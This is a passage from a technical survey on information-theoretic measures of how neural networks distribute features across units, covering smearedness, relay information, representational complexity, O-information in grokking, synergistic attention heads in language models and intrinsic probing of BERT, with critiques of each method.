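Suppose a hidden unit always stores the block's size, and both sizes are equally likely. When the sensors already identify the size, the unit adds no information. When the sensors leave the two sizes equally likely, it adds 1 bit. If the sensors identify the size a quarter of the time and otherwise give no information about it, $R$ is 0.75 bits.

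Conditioning on the sensors can also raise the total. For example, if a hidden unit equals the exclusive-or of the block's size and a sensor that is on at random half the time, the unit alone carries no information about size, but the unit and sensor together determine it completely. $R$ is then 1 bit, and $I(W;B;S)$ is −1. The group's earlier experiments found that this term is mostly negative, so agents often have more information about the world when their hidden states and sensors are read together.

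Hintze and colleagues reduced the world to three binary features, which they call concepts: whether the block is small or large, whether it is to the agent's left or right, and whether it is moving left or right. Marstaller and colleagues made a similar choice, and acknowledge that it reflects the experimenters' view of what matters and leaves out anything else an agent may store.

The same formula applied to one feature and one unit gives an entry in a matrix of concepts by nodes,

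$$M_{fu} = H(W_f : B_u \mid S),$$

with three rows for the features and ten columns for the units. It is the same kind of table that the gap and completeness start from, except that each entry now leaves out what the sensors already provide.

### Smearedness

Hintze and colleagues measure the overlap between two entries as the smaller of the two. Their example is a unit with 0.2 bits of information about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. The overlaps are 0.2 for direction and location, 0.3 for location and size, and 0.2 for direction and size, for a total of 0.7 bits. If the unit had one bit about location and nothing else, the total would be 0.

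Adding these overlaps over the whole matrix can answer two different questions, depending on which pairs one compares:

$$S_{\text{within}} = \sum_{u} \sum_{f<g} \min(M_{fu}, M_{gu}), \qquad S_{\text{across}} = \sum_{f} \sum_{u<v} \min(M_{fu}, M_{fv}).$$

$S_{\text{within}}$ compares pairs of features in the same unit, so it is high when units hold several features. $S_{\text{across}}$ compares pairs of units for the same feature, so it is high when several units hold that feature. Hintze and colleagues call the two scores node-smearedness and concept-smearedness, but they assign these names one way in their text and the opposite way in their formulas, so this section uses subscripts instead.

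The four test codes store a single feature, so only $S_{\text{across}}$ applies. We assume the sensors are uninformative. The local code scores 0 because it has one entry of 1 bit and three of 0, which makes the minimum of every pair 0. In the copied code, each of the six pairs of units overlaps by 1 bit, so the score is 6. In the noisy copies, each of the six pairs overlaps by 0.189 bits, so the score is about 1.13. The parity code scores 0 because every entry is 0.

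A feature that exists only in the joint pattern of four units gets the same smearedness score, 0, as a feature in one unit. Completeness computed from mutual information is undefined for parity, so the researcher can tell that something is wrong. With a smearedness of 0, the researcher can tell only by also checking whether the row of the matrix contains any information.

Neither smearedness score is normalised. Doubling every entry in the matrix doubles both scores, although the arrangement stays the same. Both scores also depend on the number of pairs. Ten units form 45 pairs, so three one-bit features can give an $S_{\text{across}}$ of up to 135 bits, whereas $S_{\text{within}}$ can't exceed 30. A controller that stores more information in total or has more hidden units will therefore tend to look more smeared.

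### Three controllers compared

Markov Brains had the lowest smearedness on both scores, LSTMs came next and RNNs had the highest. The difference is also visible in the matrices. The Markov Brain matrices are mostly dark with a few bright entries, while in the RNNs nearly every unit carries some information about every feature.

Hintze and colleagues also traced the ancestors of the final agents to see how these ways of storing information developed. In Markov Brains, particular hidden states came to hold the direction of drift early in evolution. In LSTMs, the amount of information in each unit kept changing over the generations. RNNs used nearly all their units for direction throughout, though they occasionally relied more on a couple of them. These differences probably arise because a mutation in a Markov Brain changes one gate and the few states connected to it, while a changed weight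 in a fully connected network can affect all the hidden values.

Markov Brains may store more than their low scores reflect. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) evolved Markov Brains on a memory task in which an agent receives one random bit per step and must output the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. Of 250 runs, 100 reached perfect performance. For each output, Bohm and colleagues searched all 255 non-empty sets of the eight memory units for the smallest set that predicts it, and they call the size of that set the feature's fragmentation. Fragmentation is the reading count with a chosen share of the feature's entropy as the target.

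Bohm and colleagues show four of the perfect brains in detail. In two of them, a single unit predicts each output. A third needs three units for one of its outputs. In the fourth, two units together hold one output as a parity code. The researchers describe this pair as encrypted, because each unit is the key to the other, and report that such pairs are common in evolved Markov Brains. Smearedness misses parity codes, so it would miss this pair. The block-catching agents may have no such pairs, but their smearedness scores can't rule them out.

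### Smearedness and sensor noise

Hintze and colleagues suspected that smeared representations make a controller fragile. To test this, they randomly chose sensor readings, with a set probability, and replaced each with a random 0 or 1. They ran every agent 20 times at each noise level and averaged its performance. Markov Brains, which had the least smeared representations, tolerated noise best, followed by LSTMs and then RNNs, which had the most smeared. The researchers conclude that less smeared representations protect an agent from noise.

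The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The regression line between robustness and smearedness runs through only three points, the means of the three groups, and two unrelated rankings of three items are exactly reversed by chance one time in six. The underlying scatter plot also includes agents that never reached perfect play, and an agent that does badly without noise will usually do badly with it.

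The controllers also differ in ways other than smearedness. Markov Brains use binary states and sparse wiring, while the other two use continuous values and full connections. A sparsely wired controller might depend on fewer sensor readings, which would protect it from sensor noise and also keep its matrix sparse. Separating these explanations requires comparing agents that have the same type of controller but differ in smearedness.

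### Relay information

$R$ measures information in the hidden units, whether or not anything downstream uses it. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure that also includes the output. They treat a classifier as a channel from the correct label $X_{\text{in}}$ through the hidden units $Y$ to the network's answer $X_{\text{out}}$. All the information that the answer has about the label must pass through the hidden layer. To find out which units it passes through, they divide the layer into a candidate set $Y_R$ and the remaining units $Y_0$, and define the relay information as

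$$I_R = H(X_{\text{in}}; X_{\text{out}}; Y_R \mid Y_0).$$

Relay information is the information shared by the label, the answer and the candidate set of units, given the state of the remaining units. Replacing the label and the answer with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the digit is a 3, gives the relay information for one class.

A layer of 20 units has more than a million non-empty subsets, so Hintze and Adami search them greedily. They start with all the units in $Y_R$, calculate how much relay information would remain after moving each one to $Y_0$, and permanently move the unit whose removal reduces it least. They repeat this until $Y_R$ is empty. The search takes 210 evaluations for 20 units and took about 30 seconds for all ten digits, compared with 24 hours for testing every subset. From these times, they estimate that the greedy search could handle a layer of 1,000 units in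 a day.

When information is stored redundantly, the search can miss the smallest set of units that relays it. In Hintze and Adami's example, three units together relay the information, and two other units together relay the same information. While all five remain, removing any one loses no information, so the search chooses arbitrarily which to remove. If it removes one of the pair, it ends up with the set of three.

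Conditioning on $Y_0$ causes another problem. If a classifier is always correct and its four hidden units all copy its answer, the other three units add no information once one copy is moved to $Y_0$. $I_R$ therefore falls from 1 bit to 0, and the removed copy looks indispensable. In the parity code, the three units left in $Y_R$ still determine the bit once the removed unit is known, so removing it appears to have no effect. For an always-correct classifier, the drop in $I_R$ after the first removal equals the removed unit's own mutual information with the feature.

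That conflicts with Hintze and Adami's statement that removing a redundant unit should lose no information. The proof in the appendix to *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* drops the conditioning and uses only the information in the remaining units. The loss from removing a unit is then the information that can't be recovered from the others, which is 0 bits for each copy and 1 bit for each unit of the parity code.

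Once one parity unit is removed, however, removing the other three loses no more information, so they would look irrelevant. Hintze and Adami therefore give each unit a running total of the losses up to and including its own removal, which they call aggregated relay information. The table shows the unconditioned version of this measure for the test codes, based on the information that the remaining units carry about the stored bit. The last column gives $S_{\text{across}}$, calculated from the running totals.

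| Code | $S_{\text{across}}$ from single units | Cost of removing one unit first | Running totals, in order of removal | $S_{\text{across}}$ from running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0 | 1 for unit 1, 0 for the rest | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Copied | 6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Noisy copies | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.35, 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

The running totals correct the error on parity but introduce the opposite error on copies. The search discards three of the four copies and assigns all the value to the last one, which makes the copied code indistinguishable from the local code. Two smearedness scores can therefore disagree completely about the same network if one starts from single units and the other from relay information.

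### Knockouts in digit classifiers

Hintze and Adami tested the measure on networks that classify MNIST images, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their full network had 20 hidden units and learned all ten digits together, reaching 96% accuracy. For comparison, they trained ten small networks, one per digit, with two hidden units each, to 98% accuracy. They then joined these into a composite network, so they knew in advance which two units served each digit.

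They grouped each unit's values into two clusters before calculating any information. Even so, 20 binary units have about a million possible patterns, and if many of these occur, the 60,000 training images are too few to estimate how often each one does. The entropy of the hidden layer was about 3.32 bits, equivalent to ten equally common patterns. A 20-unit layer with only ten patterns would be highly redundant, because at most nine of its units are needed to tell the patterns apart.

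In the composite network, the search correctly identified the pair of units for each digit, and removing either unit of a pair usually caused a large loss. The full network had no such structure. Information about each digit passed through many overlapping units, and many of the units that relayed it caused little loss when removed, which suggests that others held the same information. In an exhaustive search of a million subsets, fewer than 0.9% did better than the ones the greedy search selected. This is a good result, but there could still be thousands of better subsets.

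To check whether the network used the units that the measure identified, Hintze and Adami knocked out sets of them by fixing their activations at 0 and measured the effect on accuracy. They considered fixing units at 1 or −1 instead, but a unit that is always at 1 would then appear to have no function. Larger sets tend to relay more information and to do more damage when removed, so they included set size in the regression as well as relay information. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage for the composite network and at least 45% for the full network, and it predicted damage better than set size in both. The measure reflects what the network uses, but in an ordinarily trained network as much as half of the variation in damage may come from something else.

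Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, used relay information to make a comparison that wasn't possible with the three controllers. They trained networks of the same design, each with 20 hidden units, using several rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks at each rate. For each network, they built a matrix of aggregated relay information for ten digits by 20 units and used it to calculate smearing, the extent to which each unit relayed information about several digits. Networks with less smearing were more accurate on images altered to fool them.

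This is better evidence than three group means, but the correlation pools networks with different dropout rates. Dropout increased smearedness over a wide range of rates, and high rates also made the networks easier to fool, so dropout may account for part of the correlation. Sardar and colleagues also found that smearedness fell as they widened the hidden layer from 10 to 30 units. They attribute this at least partly to how the score depends on matrix size, and advise against comparing smearedness between networks of different sizes.

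## How many neurons must be read together in small classifiers

Hintze and Adami reduced each hidden unit to two values before calculating any information. A step like this is necessary because the mutual information between a label and the exact activations of an ordinary network is close to meaningless. In *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) took this step during training instead of afterwards. This let them measure how many units must be read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label.

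### Infinite or constant information

An ordinary network is deterministic and its activations have many decimal places, so two different images almost never produce exactly the same activation vector. An ideal decoder could therefore identify the image from the activations, however small the differences, and look up its label. The layer's information about the label thus equals the label's entropy, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common digits. This value is the same in every layer, before and after training. If the inputs are continuous, the layer's information about them is infinite.

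Single units have the same problem. A real-valued unit would usually take a different value for each of 60,000 images, so it would contain all 3.32 bits by itself. Nearly every layer would then look like the copied code.

In an influential 2017 study, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted activations into bins and plotted each layer's information about the input and the label over training. Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues showed in 2019 that these estimates were not the true mutual information of the network's variables, because the next layer receives the exact activations, not the bins. Ehrlich and colleagues consider the binned estimates at best a measure of how the activations cluster. The same caution applies to Hintze and Adami's two clusters per unit, since their networks also computed with the exact values.

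Goldfeld and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to every activation. Ehrlich and colleagues instead restricted each unit to eight or four possible values. During training, the network rounds each activation up or down at random, with probabilities that depend on its distance from the two nearest levels. During evaluation, it rounds to the nearest level. The weights keep full precision. The next layer receives only the rounded values, so the rest of the network can't use any information that rounding removes. A unit with eight levels can hold at most 3 bits, so no single unit can identify all ten digits.

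### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the information that several units have about a target into parts that don't overlap. For a target $T$ and two units there are four parts:

$$I(T;S_1,S_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

The redundant part is available from either unit, each unique part from one unit only, and the synergistic part only from both together. The information in the first unit alone is $\text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$, and the information in the second is $\text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$.

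Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* that this makes three equations for four unknowns. For example, two of the noisy copies from the test codes carry 0.189 bits each and 0.332 bits together, which is 0.046 bits less than the sum. This difference equals redundancy minus synergy. It could come from 0.046 bits of redundancy and no synergy, or equally from 0.189 bits of redundancy and 0.143 bits of synergy. Mutual information alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the researcher has to add a definition of redundancy.

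For each value of the target, Williams and Beer find how much each unit reveals about it and keep the smaller amount. They then average these amounts across the values. Ehrlich and colleagues use a later measure, shared exclusions, which is the information gained from learning that at least one of the units' readings holds, without learning which.

Suppose two units store the two binary digits of a label that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. When the label is 3, both units are on. Learning that "the first unit is on or the second unit is on" rules out only label 0, so the redundancy is $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits. Each unit alone gives 1 bit, so 0.585 bits are unique to each. The total is 2 bits, which leaves 0.415 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each unit provides 1 bit about every label, even though the two bits are different. A third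 measure, which Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014, gives no redundancy.

| Redundancy measure | Redundant bits | Unique bits in each unit | Synergistic bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would probably choose the last row for this example, since each unit stores its own digit. But researchers have proposed many redundancy measures, and no measure can have all the properties they want. Ehrlich and colleagues chose shared exclusions because it works for any number of units, uses only probabilities, and changes smoothly when the probabilities change.

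### From two units to a whole layer

With three or more units, information can be redundant between groups of units. For example, one piece might be available only from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. Each such pattern of access defines an atom, and the atoms add up to the layer's total information. Ehrlich and colleagues define an atom's degree of synergy, $m$, as the size of the smallest group that reveals it. The atom in the example has $m = 1$, because unit 3 is enough. An atom available only from units 1 and 2 together, or from units 3, 4 and 5 together, has $m = 2$.

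Representational complexity is the average of $m$ over all atoms, weighted by the information $\Pi_\alpha$ in each atom $\alpha$:

$$C = \frac{1}{I(T;S)} \sum_\alpha \Pi_\alpha \, m(\alpha).$$

In the example with two binary digits, 1.585 bits are available from single units and 0.415 bits need both, so $C = (1.585 + 2 \times 0.415)/2 = 1.21$. Giving each digit a second, identical unit leaves $C$ at 1.21, and this four-unit version is one of the paper's toy codes:

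| Code | Units | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per label | 4 or 16 | 1 |
| Two binary digits, each stored twice | 4 | 1.21 |
| 16 labels as four binary digits | 4 | 1.67 |
| Exclusive-or of two eight-level units, each cut at a threshold | 2 | 1.89 |
| Parity of three such units | 3 | 2.83 |

Thorpe's local code for coloured shapes has sixteen units, one per label. Its reading count is 15, but $C$ is 1 because the one active unit is enough to identify any label. Four units can store the sixteen labels by using all sixteen of their patterns, which raises $C$ to 1.67. Identifying the label then requires all four units, but $C$ stays well below 4 because smaller groups already provide part of the information.

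Under Williams and Beer's redundancy measure, the values of $C$ in the second and third rows of the table would be 1.5 and 2.5. A value of $C$ therefore means little unless the reader knows which redundancy measure was used, and values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same measure.

$C$ also doesn't show how many units hold a feature. With Williams and Beer's measure, $C$ is 1 for both the local and the copied test code, since one unit is enough to read either. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest a companion score, the average number of alternative groups that provide the same piece of information. That score would be 1 for the local code and 4 for the copied code, but they did not compute it for their networks.

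Under shared exclusions, the copied code still has a $C$ of 1, but the local code has a $C$ of 1 only if its three idle units are constant. When they are coin flips, as in the test code, its $C$ is about 2.4. Parity has a $C$ of about 2.7 instead of 4, so the local and parity codes get similar values.

A high $C$ can come from units that vary for reasons unrelated to the label, even when one unit holds the entire answer. Suppose the label is a fair bit, one unit equals it, and a second unit takes one of eight levels at random. The second unit has only a one-in-eight chance of taking any given level, so learning that at least one of the two readings holds is almost as informative as reading the first unit. Shared exclusions therefore gives 0.83 bits of redundancy. The random unit carries no information about the label, so its unique part must be −0.83 bits to cancel the redundancy, and the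 synergy becomes 0.83 bits. This makes $C$ 1.83, nearly as high as for the exclusive-or.

### Digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers

Ehrlich and colleagues could fully analyse layers of at most five units, because the number of atoms rises from 7,579 for five units to over 7.8 million for six. They designed their networks around this limit. Their digit classifier takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and narrows to three successive layers of five units, followed by ten output units. With eight levels per unit, the classifier averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and about 95% on the test images over 20 training runs.

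The other network classifies images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, followed by fully connected layers of 128, 32, 5 and 5 units. Only the fully connected layers use eight levels. Accuracy over ten runs averaged 99.9% on the training images but 68.9% on the test images.

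In the digit classifier, $C$ fell during training and was lower in each successive layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, $C$ stayed level or rose slightly for about ten epochs (passes through the training data), then fell to nearly 1. It was again lower in the later of the two five-unit layers.

The hidden layers appear to have moved towards simple codes even when the output did not require it. With ten output units that stand for one class each, the output has a $C$ of 1, and the hidden layers could simply be copying its structure. To test this, the researchers trained digit classifiers with four output units that encode the label in binary, which has a $C$ of 1.46. The hidden layers still had a $C$ below 1.46.

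The evidence supports the claim that by the end of training most of the label information is available from single units. The University of Göttingen's press release *Looking deep into the Network* (2023) goes further and describes the result as information being spread across fewer neurons towards the output. $C$ can't establish that, because a layer whose five units all held the same information would also have a $C$ of 1.

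The high values early in training are harder to interpret. The label could have been stored in joint patterns, or units could still have varied a lot between images of the same class, as the random eight-level unit did above. Such variation usually decreases as a classifier trains, and it would raise $C$ under shared exclusions however the label was stored. Repeating the analysis with Williams and Beer's redundancy, which gives a $C$ of 1 in the example with the random unit, would help distinguish these explanations.

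The measurements on test images fit either explanation. The results so far have no sampling error because they cover every image the network was trained on. Late in training, $C$ was consistently higher on test images than on training images. The gap was widest when the researchers shuffled the MNIST labels, so that a network could learn them only by memorising. Five such runs reached 30% accuracy on the training images and stayed at chance, 10%, on the test images. $C$ peaked at around epoch 200 on both sets, then fell on the training images but remained much higher on the test images. The researchers suggest that $C$ might help in studying overfitting, but draw no firm conclusion. The near-minimal $C$ in the CIFAR-10 network was measured on training images, almost all of which it had learned to classify correctly, and does not describe its behaviour on new images.

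### Wider layers

A layer of practical size has far more than five units, so one option is to analyse a random sample. Ehrlich and colleagues drew 26 random samples for each of the 20 runs, each containing five of the ten units in an earlier layer of the digit classifier. $C$ still fell over training, but with large differences between samples.

Sampling gives no bound on the true value, because it can err in both directions. It misses any information that requires more units than the sample contains, as it would in the parity code. It can also make information look harder to read than it is. If the exclusive-or of units 1 and 2 equals a bit that unit 3 holds alone, a sample containing only units 1 and 2 requires two units to read it, while the full layer requires one. (Random subsets are more useful for studying redundancy, which is a separate question.)

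The alternative is to merge units into groups and treat each group as one large unit. If every group has $d$ units and $\tilde{C}$ is the complexity of the groups, then

$$\tilde{C} \leq C \leq d\,\tilde{C}.$$

The lower bound holds because a set of units can't include units from more groups than it has members. The upper bound holds because reading a whole group means reading at most $d$ units. With Williams and Beer's redundancy, two of the test codes reach these bounds. Pairing the copied units gives $\tilde{C} = 1$, which equals the true value. Pairing the parity units gives $\tilde{C} = 2$, while the true value is 4.

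With the ten units merged into five pairs, $\tilde{C}$ fell over training much as $C$ did in the five-unit layers. This is better evidence than the samples, but the bound quickly becomes too loose as the groups grow. For a layer of 1,000 units in five groups, a $\tilde{C}$ of 1 would mean only that $C$ lies between 1 and 200.

### Averaging over every group

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, avoid atoms altogether. They take all groups of $k-1$ units, average the uncertainty about the target that remains after reading each group, and subtract the same average for groups of $k$ units:

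$$D_k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k-1}} \sum_{|a|=k-1} H(T \mid S_a) - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{|a|=k} H(T \mid S_a).$$

Each $D_k$ is the average gain from reading one more unit, so it can't be negative, and the $n$ values add up to the layer's mutual information with the target. Ehrlich and colleagues reprint the formula with the two terms swapped. This appears to be a misprint, since the values would then add up to minus that amount.

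To compare the two approaches, Ehrlich and colleagues averaged $k$, weighted by $D_k$. In the digit classifier, this average fell only in the first epochs and then fluctuated at a fairly high level, with no consistent order between layers. They find the steady fall of $C$ more intuitive and consider $C$ better founded.

The disagreement between $C$ and the mean order in the digit classifier doesn't show that either is wrong, because they measure different things. $C$ is based on the smallest group of units that reveals a piece of information, while the mean order, the average of $k$, is based on groups chosen at random. In the local test code, a random group of $k$ units contains the informative one with probability $k/4$, so each extra unit adds a quarter of a bit on average and the mean order is $(1+2+3+4)/4 = 2.5$. A network whose units each specialised in one class could therefore have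 a $C$ near 1 and still have a high mean order.

This simpler approach mixes unique with redundant information in $D_1$, which Reing and colleagues acknowledge and regard as unavoidable with so few terms. The number of groups still doubles with every added unit. For larger systems, they trained neural networks to estimate a version of these quantities that has no separate target. On data whose only structure was a parity relation among five variables, all of the information (0.69 nats, or 1 bit) belongs to the fifth order, but the networks' estimates were 0.65 nats for the fourth order and 0.41 for the fifth.

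Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found two averages over the atoms that don't depend on the redundancy measure:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{\sum_i I(T;S_i)}{I(T;S)}, \qquad \bar{v} = \frac{\sum_i I(T;S_i \mid S_{-i})}{I(T;S)}.$$

Here $S_{-i}$ means all units except unit $i$. The average redundancy $\bar{r}$ is the number of units that can each provide a typical piece of information on their own. The average vulnerability $\bar{v}$ is the number of units that are each indispensable for providing a typical piece. Its numerator adds up the information lost by removing each unit before any others, a quantity that appeared in the discussion of relay information.

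| Code | $C$ (Williams and Beer) | Mean order from $D_k$ | $\bar{r}$ | $\bar{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Noisy copies | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Either of the last two columns is enough to distinguish all four codes, and neither requires choosing a definition of redundancy. But both can miss structure, such as information that can be read from any two of three units but not from one. That information adds 0 to both averages, because no unit provides it alone and removing any one unit doesn't lose it.

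Computing the two averages for $n$ units takes only about $2n$ information values, so Gutknecht and colleagues recommend them for systems with tens or hundreds of variables. They applied the averages to an image classifier and an autoencoder and found that the two changed in different ways across layers and during training. Estimating each value can still be hard, as it was for relay information, because ten units with eight levels each have over a billion possible patterns.

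### Synergy during grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for changes in synergy that precede this improvement. They trained networks with 250 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 97 (giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97), using 40% of the possible sums and five random seeds per setting.

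Their measure was the O-information of a set of variables,

$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z) + \sum_j \left[ H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j}) \right],$$

which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. They clustered the 250 units into ten groups of similar units and searched all combinations of two to ten groups for the lowest and highest values.

With little weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), the networks began with low synergy and high redundancy. Synergy then rose, fell, and rose again before the networks generalised. As test accuracy improved, synergy fell and redundancy increased. Stronger weight decay removed the dip between the two rises and shortened the delay before generalisation. In runs that eventually generalised, synergy had a small peak early in training. Runs with very strong weight decay had lower synergy and never generalised. Clauw and colleagues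 say they would need more models and statistical tests to confirm that the early peak predicts generalisation.

O-information is computed without a target variable, so this synergy isn't necessarily about the answer to the sum. For the units of the parity test code, $\Omega$ is 0, the same as for the local code, because the four parity units are independent coin flips when the stored bit is left out. Adding the bit as a fifth variable lowers $\Omega$ to −3. The estimate also relied on a Gaussian copula, which describes the dependence between variables only through their pairwise correlations. Such an estimate can detect synergy in a noisy sum but not in parity, where every pairwise correlation is zero.

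Clauw and colleagues tested the role of the synergistic units by training them alone, with all the others set to zero. With strong weight decay, this smaller network generalised in fewer epochs than the original. But the units outside the synergistic set performed similarly in the same test, so the evidence that synergy mattered is weak. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) uses the same measure, O-information, to study grokking in tensor networks, which are models built from linked arrays of numbers. The paper applies it to three variables, in which case it equals an older quantity called interaction information.

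### A synergistic core in language models

Studies of large models usually limit the number of atoms by considering only two sources at a time. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the redundancy measure of Bertschinger and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) minimises the total information while keeping each source's relationship with the target fixed, and takes the amount lost as the synergy. Two sources always give four atoms, so neither approach can show how many units must be read together.

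Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, examined pairs of attention heads, the components of a language model that gather information from earlier words. They gave the models prompts in six categories, ranging from grammar correction to abstract reasoning, and had each model generate a response of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used experts instead of heads. Experts are sub-networks that the model chooses among.

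They used the pair's own activity at the next token as the target, rather than a label, and measured the synergy and redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. For each head, they averaged these values over all pairs containing it, then ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the middle layers were the most synergistic and the early and late layers the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints, this pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually.

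These values don't describe how a model stores any particular feature. The length of a head's output is also a poor summary of its content, since vectors of equal length can point in unrelated directions. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and their omission of the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store its facts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that the results reflect only synergy within pairs. A search through pairs would find nothing in the four-unit parity code.

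The redundancy measure matters here too, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use Williams and Beer's formula, which can give positive synergy for unrelated units. If two independent binary units each keep their value from one step to the next, predicting their joint next state is the same problem as the two binary digits above, and the formula gives 1 bit of synergy. Some of the measured synergy could therefore come from heads whose activity is steady over time but unrelated to that of other heads.

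The interventions give better evidence that the ranking identifies something important. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. On a mathematics benchmark, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy least. This would be expected if redundant heads can substitute for one another. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, which may matter for other reasons. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of position.

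Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy in five runs per condition. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. They attribute this to reinforcement learning encouraging generalisation and supervised training encouraging memorisation, but they tested only one model on one kind of task.

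## Finding the neurons that carry grammar in BERT

Ehrlich and colleagues could fully analyse layers of at most five units. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 768 units in each layer and gives every word in a sentence its own activation vector. For layers this large, researchers look for a small set of units from which a classifier can read a property such as tense, instead of dividing the information into atoms. BERT is now mostly of historical interest, but it was the test case for these methods, and the objections to them apply equally to newer models.

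Most probing studies train a classifier on a whole activation vector to show that some property can be predicted from it. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call this extrinsic probing. Intrinsic probing also searches for the units that hold the property and tests whether a few of them are enough to predict it. This estimates the reading count, but uses a particular kind of classifier instead of the ideal decoder and requires most of the information rather than all of it.

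### The cost of searching subsets

A layer of 768 units has $2^{768}$ subsets, or about $10^{231}$, and about $10^{79}$ of them contain exactly 50 units. These are too many to test one by one, so the usual shortcut is a greedy search, which finds the best single unit and then repeatedly adds the unit that helps most. If every candidate set needs its own probe, the search takes 768 probes for the first unit, 767 for the second and 719 for the fiftieth, or 37,175 in total. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives 37,893, which is the sum for 51 steps. Both totals are for one property in one language.

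In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019), Dalvi and colleagues avoided the search by training a single linear classifier on all the units and ranking the units by the size of their weights. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) reports that Dalvi and colleagues found information spread across many units but unevenly, with more of it in the top-ranked ones.

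Weights take little computation to obtain, but they can be misleading when units duplicate one another, as they were with the lasso earlier. Dalvi and colleagues combined the lasso penalty with a penalty on squared weights, which splits the weight equally among identical units. Four copies of a useful unit each get a quarter of the weight, so all four can rank below a less informative unit that has no copy. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred to score a set of units by how well a probe predicts the property from those units, and looked for a probe that would make this computationally practical.

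### One Gaussian per value

Their probe needs training only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present, it describes the activations of all words with that value by a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions):

$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v).$$

The mean $\mu_v$ lists the average activation of each unit, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. To classify a new word, the probe computes the likelihood of the word's activations under each Gaussian, multiplies it by how common each value is, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

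If a set of units follows a Gaussian, any subset of them does too, with parameters taken directly from the full model. A probe for units 12 and 305, for example, uses entries 12 and 305 of each mean and the four entries of each covariance matrix where those units' rows and columns meet. It needs no further training. The greedy search still evaluates 37,175 subsets, but each evaluation is quick.

The full covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, often far more than the data can determine. With fewer words than units, the plain estimate would have zero variance in some directions. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prevent this with a Bayesian prior, which pulls the estimate towards a matrix in which the units are uncorrelated.

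### Turning a probe's loss into bits

The probe's errors give a lower bound on mutual information. A probe's loss on a word is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct value. Its expected loss equals the true remaining uncertainty about the property plus a penalty for getting the probabilities wrong, and this penalty can't be negative. For a set $C$ of units and $N$ held-out words, therefore,

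$$I(V; H_C) \;\gtrsim\; H(V) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right).$$

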